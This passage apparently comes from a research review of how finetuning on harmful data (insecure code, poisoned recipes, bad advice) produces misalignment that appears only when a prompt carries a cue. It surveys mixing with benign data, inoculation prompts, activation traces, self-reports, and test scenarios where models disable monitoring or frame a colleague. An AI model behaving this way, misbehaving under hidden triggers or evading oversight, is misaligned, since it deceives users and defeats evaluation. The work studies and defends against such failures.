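Without the cue, 10% chat data prevented nearly all the misalignment. With the cue, cutting insecure code from 90% of the mixture to 20% lowered GPT-4o's misalignment rate by only about a ninth and GPT-4.1's by just over a quarter. The chat data may still have helped somewhat. When GPT-4o was trained on insecure code alone, prompts that evoked coding raised its misalignment rate from 20% to 65%. But those prompts differed from the ones used to test the mixtures, so the gap between 65% and the 25% seen with chat data doesn't cleanly measure how much the chat data helped.

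Other coding cues raised the rate, including a note that the user is a Python programmer. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern with insecure code and with bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner, which few testers would see as a warning sign.

Some individual questions gave odd results that the averages don't show. When the user offered to grant one wish, GPT-4o's cued misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell as the share rose further. Chance is an unlikely explanation because there were six training runs at each of three proportions. A forecast that averages the two datasets' projections always moves in one direction as the share changes, so it can't reproduce this rise and fall.

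Dubiński and colleagues mixed poisoned fish recipes with harmless ones, and the cue was any mention of fish or the sea. With 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, but never to the matching question that didn't mention fishing. The paper's main text reports no misalignment on generic prompts at any proportion of poisoned recipes, but its appendix shows some in GPT-4.1 at only 10%.

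### Benign data afterwards

Dubiński and colleagues also finetuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 chat examples. After all 10,000, 0.41% of answers under the Python instruction were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. Each condition had 2,400 answers, so this is roughly ten misaligned answers against one, and the gap is uncertain based on this model alone. However, cued misalignment also persisted in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and when the chat data came from Alpaca.

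Training on the chat data last left a cued rate less than a fiftieth of the rate expected from mixing the two datasets. The original insecure-code set has 6,000 examples, so 10,000 chat examples bring its share of all the training data to 37.5%. If the cued rate rises steadily with the share, as Dubiński and colleagues report, a mixture with that share would have a cued rate between 22% and 25%.

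A toy model with two weights shows why order could matter. Describe an ordinary prompt as $(1,0)$ and a prompt with the cue as $(1,1)$, so that one weight acts on every prompt and the other only on the cue. Dataset A pairs the cued prompt with a misalignment score of 1, and B pairs the ordinary prompt with 0. Gradient descent on the squared error from zero weights, run to completion, gives these scores:

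| Training | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with cue |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.5 | 1 |
| A and B mixed | 0 | 1 |
| A, then B | 0 | 0.5 |

In the mixture, B pushes the shared weight to zero, but A is still present and raises the cue weight to compensate. If B comes afterwards, A is no longer there to make up for what B removes. The toy model reproduces the order of the results but leaves far more misalignment after sequential training than GPT-4o showed, perhaps because real features overlap and training on ordinary chat also changes GPT-4o's response to coding prompts.

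### Rewording the training prompts

The "educational-insecure" dataset had seemed harmless in the original tests. Dubiński and colleagues gave the standard questions a classroom framing like the one in the dataset's prompts, and GPT-4.1 models trained on the dataset gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same framing, so the framing alone doesn't explain the result. For GPT-4o models trained on the educational-insecure dataset, the rate was only 0.3%.

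Inoculation prompting is a related method that adds the same system prompt to every harmful training example to give a reason for the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on a dataset that leads GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler when a prompt contains a certain formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the model did so in 31% of answers to prompts with that instruction. Training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this in most runs when the test had no system prompt. Restoring the training prompt at test time raised the rate to almost 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers, so a cue can work through shared wording even when its meaning is reversed.

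Some models showed less conditional misalignment when trained on their own answers. GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt that asked for them. With that prompt restored, 11.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned after training on its own false answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Training on its own answers also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B. Across five datasets in another comparison, conditional misalignment rose with the loss on the training data. A developer could compute that loss before training, so it is a promising predictor, though so far only for inoculated data.

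### Cues without any benign data

Conditional misalignment can arise even when the finetuning data has no benign examples to teach the model when not to misbehave. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) finetuned three open models only on bad medical advice, with every prompt asking for the answer between a start tag and an end tag. Misalignment on the standard questions was 12.2% to 22.8% with that instruction and 0.0% to 1.0% without it. Models trained on the same kind of advice without the tags had rates of 9.5% to 23.5%. Adding benign medical examples to the tagged data gave similar results, with rates of 11.8% to 21.8% with the instruction and at most 0.5% without it.

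So a sufficiently distinctive cue can confine misalignment without a second dataset. In the toy model, if the cue feature has a value of 3 instead of 1, training on A alone leaves a score of only 0.1 on the ordinary prompt, because the model fits A mostly through the cue weight.

Saxena concludes that the models respond to the cue's meaning, because reworded instructions still produced misalignment (10.0% and 11.2%, compared with 21.8% for the original wording). But the reworded versions contained the same two tags, so the models may have reacted to those. In a second experiment, the instruction was to begin with "it looks like a duck", and the rate was 17.5% with this phrase and 23.8% with "it quacks like a duck". These rates are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests about 80 answers per condition, so the difference between the two phrases could easily be chance.

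### A predictor checked only on standard questions

For GPT-4o, a rule that forecasts complete protection for every mixture with 20% to 90% insecure code would be almost perfect on the standard questions, but wrong by more than 20 percentage points with the Python instruction. The rule predicts where the misalignment shows, so its success on the standard questions is not evidence that the benign data removed it. The misalignment rate on those questions is close to zero for all these mixtures, so a predictor that ignores the data would score about as well as a good one.

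Counteraction therefore needs a context attached to it. Suppose a share $p$ of test prompts contains the cue. The measured counteraction is then

$$C=(1-p)\,C_{\text{ordinary}}+p\,C_{\text{cue}}.$$

In an invented example, a developer compares two protective datasets, $B_1$ and $B_2$, and uses a test in which 10% of prompts contain the cue. The rates of harmful answers are:

| Training data | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with cue | Test average |
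|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 20% | 40% | 22.0% |
| A with $B_1$ | 1% | 40% | 4.9% |
| A with $B_2$ | 8% | 10% | 8.2% |

$B_1$ lowers the average by 17.1 points, more than three quarters of the total, but has no effect on prompts that contain the cue. The test average is lower with $B_1$ than with $B_2$, but $B_2$ is safer for any product in which more than about 19% of prompts contain the cue. In a coding assistant where half the prompts contain it, the rates would be 20.5% with $B_1$ and 9% with $B_2$. A predictor fitted to the test average would recommend $B_1$, the wrong dataset for that product.

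Geometric methods can in principle make a separate prediction for each context, because adding the cue to a prompt changes the hidden state. Mai and Kaczér's results suggest that the predicted counteraction should be stronger for benign data whose prompts mention the harmful subject.

### Traces of the harmful data in activations

One could try to avoid choosing test prompts by looking for signs of the harmful data inside the trained model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes such a sign. The method runs the original and finetuned models on unrelated web text and averages the difference between their hidden states at each of the first five tokens. Steering the finetuned model with this average difference makes its output resemble the finetuning data, even when the prompt is unrelated to that data.

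The researchers suspected that the trace was a form of overfitting to a narrow dataset, so they mixed ordinary pretraining text into the finetuning data. They trained three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 40,000 documents asserting a false fact, such as a professional consensus that cakes should bake at 450°F, and added up to 80,000 pretraining samples. Adding one sample for every ten documents reduced the trace considerably. With two added samples per document, text generated by steering with the trace was only slightly more similar to the finetuning data than ordinary output was. In Qwen3 1.7B, however, a readout of the trace still contained some words related to the false fact, no matter how much pretraining text was added.

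A smaller trace can mean that the model learned less. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to its baseline with the smallest addition of pretraining text, but the model also absorbed the false facts less well. Training on fewer documents, with nothing mixed in, had the same two effects in Qwen3 1.7B.

The trace can also shrink while the behaviour remains. When the researchers finetuned models on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports advice, adding chat data weakened the trace but reduced misalignment only slightly. The choice of harmful dataset mattered far more than whether they added chat data. Kaczér and colleagues found much stronger protection from small amounts of benign data, possibly because of differences in the benign data or the training settings.

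The trace has a more basic limit for conditional misalignment because unrelated web text rarely contains the cue. The trace therefore mostly reflects changes the model applies everywhere, like the shared weight in the toy model. Mixing can reduce that weight to zero and leave the cue weight intact. Measuring the activation difference on prompts with and without the cue would be more informative.

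### Interleaving a model's descriptions of itself

In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested an unusual kind of protective data called self-reports, which are a model's answers to questions about itself. They finetuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences. The preferences are harmless in themselves, but training on them raised the model's average misalignment across four tests from 0.03 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tests were the standard questions, a test of truthfulness, and two scenarios in which the model could disable monitoring or frame a colleague. Interleaving self-reports into the finetuning data lowered the average more than benign instruction data or inoculation prompting did.

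Tagade and colleagues found that combining self-reports with inoculation prompting worked best. They tested the combination under eight system-prompt conditions, including no prompt, requests to be truthful or to ignore restrictions, and the inoculation prompt ("You are a malicious, evil assistant"). Less misalignment carried over to these prompts than with inoculation alone. This is better evidence than a single standard test, but every prompt was chosen for its relation to the inoculation prompt. None contained a cue from the aesthetic preferences, so the test doesn't show whether such a cue would still trigger misalignment. The model also learned fewer of the unpopular preferences under the combined method, so part of the protection may have come from the model learning less of what dataset A teaches.

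Self-reports worked less well against insecure code. Tagade and colleagues connect this to how the finetuned models answered "Who are you?" After finetuning on the aesthetic data, GPT-4.1 gave many inconsistent answers, but after insecure code it still identified itself correctly. They propose that self-reports help when finetuning has disrupted the model's identity, but a comparison of two datasets in one model is weak evidence. The insecure-code model also gave inconsistent answers about itself when asked for a Python string, so even a diagnosis based on the trained model can depend on the prompt.

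### Whether standard scoring counts too much

The usual scoring may also label too many answers as emergent misalignment, which would make the rates a predictor is tested against inaccurate. Gupta and colleagues finetuned models on two harmless sets of preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological. Under the standard thresholds, 5.88% and 4.52% of coherent answers counted as misaligned. These misaligned answers made up 4.5% and 3.9% of all 1,200 answers, about the same as the 4.01% that Kaczér and colleagues measured in their smaller model after finetuning on insecure code.

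These answers may not be scoring errors. Tagade and colleagues' model was also trained on aesthetic preferences and did badly in the scenarios about monitoring and framing a colleague, which suggests that harmless-looking data can cause real misalignment. But manual checks of other models have found clear false positives. When researchers finetuned Qwen3-4B on ordinary datasets, the judge marked some answers as misaligned because a model trained on fiction answered serious questions in a fictional style, or because a model trained to write database queries answered with a query. A judge given a description of the training data flagged far fewer answers.

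Answers that merely repeat the training task can also inflate the count of misaligned answers. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) points out that a model trained on risky financial advice will give bad advice when asked how to make a quick buck, which is one of the standard eight questions. It therefore counts an answer as emergent misalignment only if a classifier also places it outside the training subject. This correction could matter for Saxena's financial models, which gave misaligned answers 6.25% to 16.25% of the time without the cue. Saxena attributes this to the overlap between finance and general knowledge, but one question in eight can alone contribute up to 12.5 percentage points.

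Counteraction is a difference between misalignment rates, so overcounting does little harm unless it inflates some rates more than others. Benign data can cause this because it can also change the style of answers. Suppose 20% of answers are counted as misaligned after training on A, but only 14% are misaligned and the other 6% are counted because of an odd style. If B restores the normal style and changes nothing else, the measured counteraction is 6 percentage points and the real counteraction is zero. A predictor fitted to such results would partly predict changes in style.

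Discarding every answer related to the training subject would create the opposite problem. Cues work by bringing prompts closer to that subject, so the filter could remove the answers that reveal conditional misalignment. Reporting answers related to the subject separately from the rest avoids both problems.

### Sampling contexts fairly

A fair test would start by identifying the features that distinguish dataset A's examples from B's, such as subject, answer format, system prompt and recurring phrases. For each feature, the tester would write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain it, as Dubiński and colleagues did with questions on land and at sea. The test would also include reworded cues and cues with the opposite meaning. The starting model and a model trained on matching harmless data should answer the same prompts, to check whether the cue causes bad answers by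 itself.

This procedure requires access to A. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that a tester without A would guess the right cues, and trying every possibility is impractical. Broader tests help, but they can miss whole kinds of use. Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment in chat tests but left up to 70% of it in tests where the model acted as an agent.

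Domingues and colleagues finetune on five prompt templates and keep a sixth for testing. This prevents a model from scoring badly just because it recognises a training template. A test for conditional misalignment should include both familiar and new templates, because that recognition is part of what it needs to measure. Their benchmark also has modes that compare the probabilities a model gives to an aligned and a misaligned answer. These modes need no judge and could detect a shift too small to appear in sampled answers.

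Detecting rare failures takes many samples in each context. If 100 answers to prompts with a given cue contain no misaligned ones, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time after sequential training, and at that rate a sample of 100 would contain none about two times in three. The predictor should forecast a rate for each context before training, including contexts not used to fit it. The results should include the worst context as well as the average.
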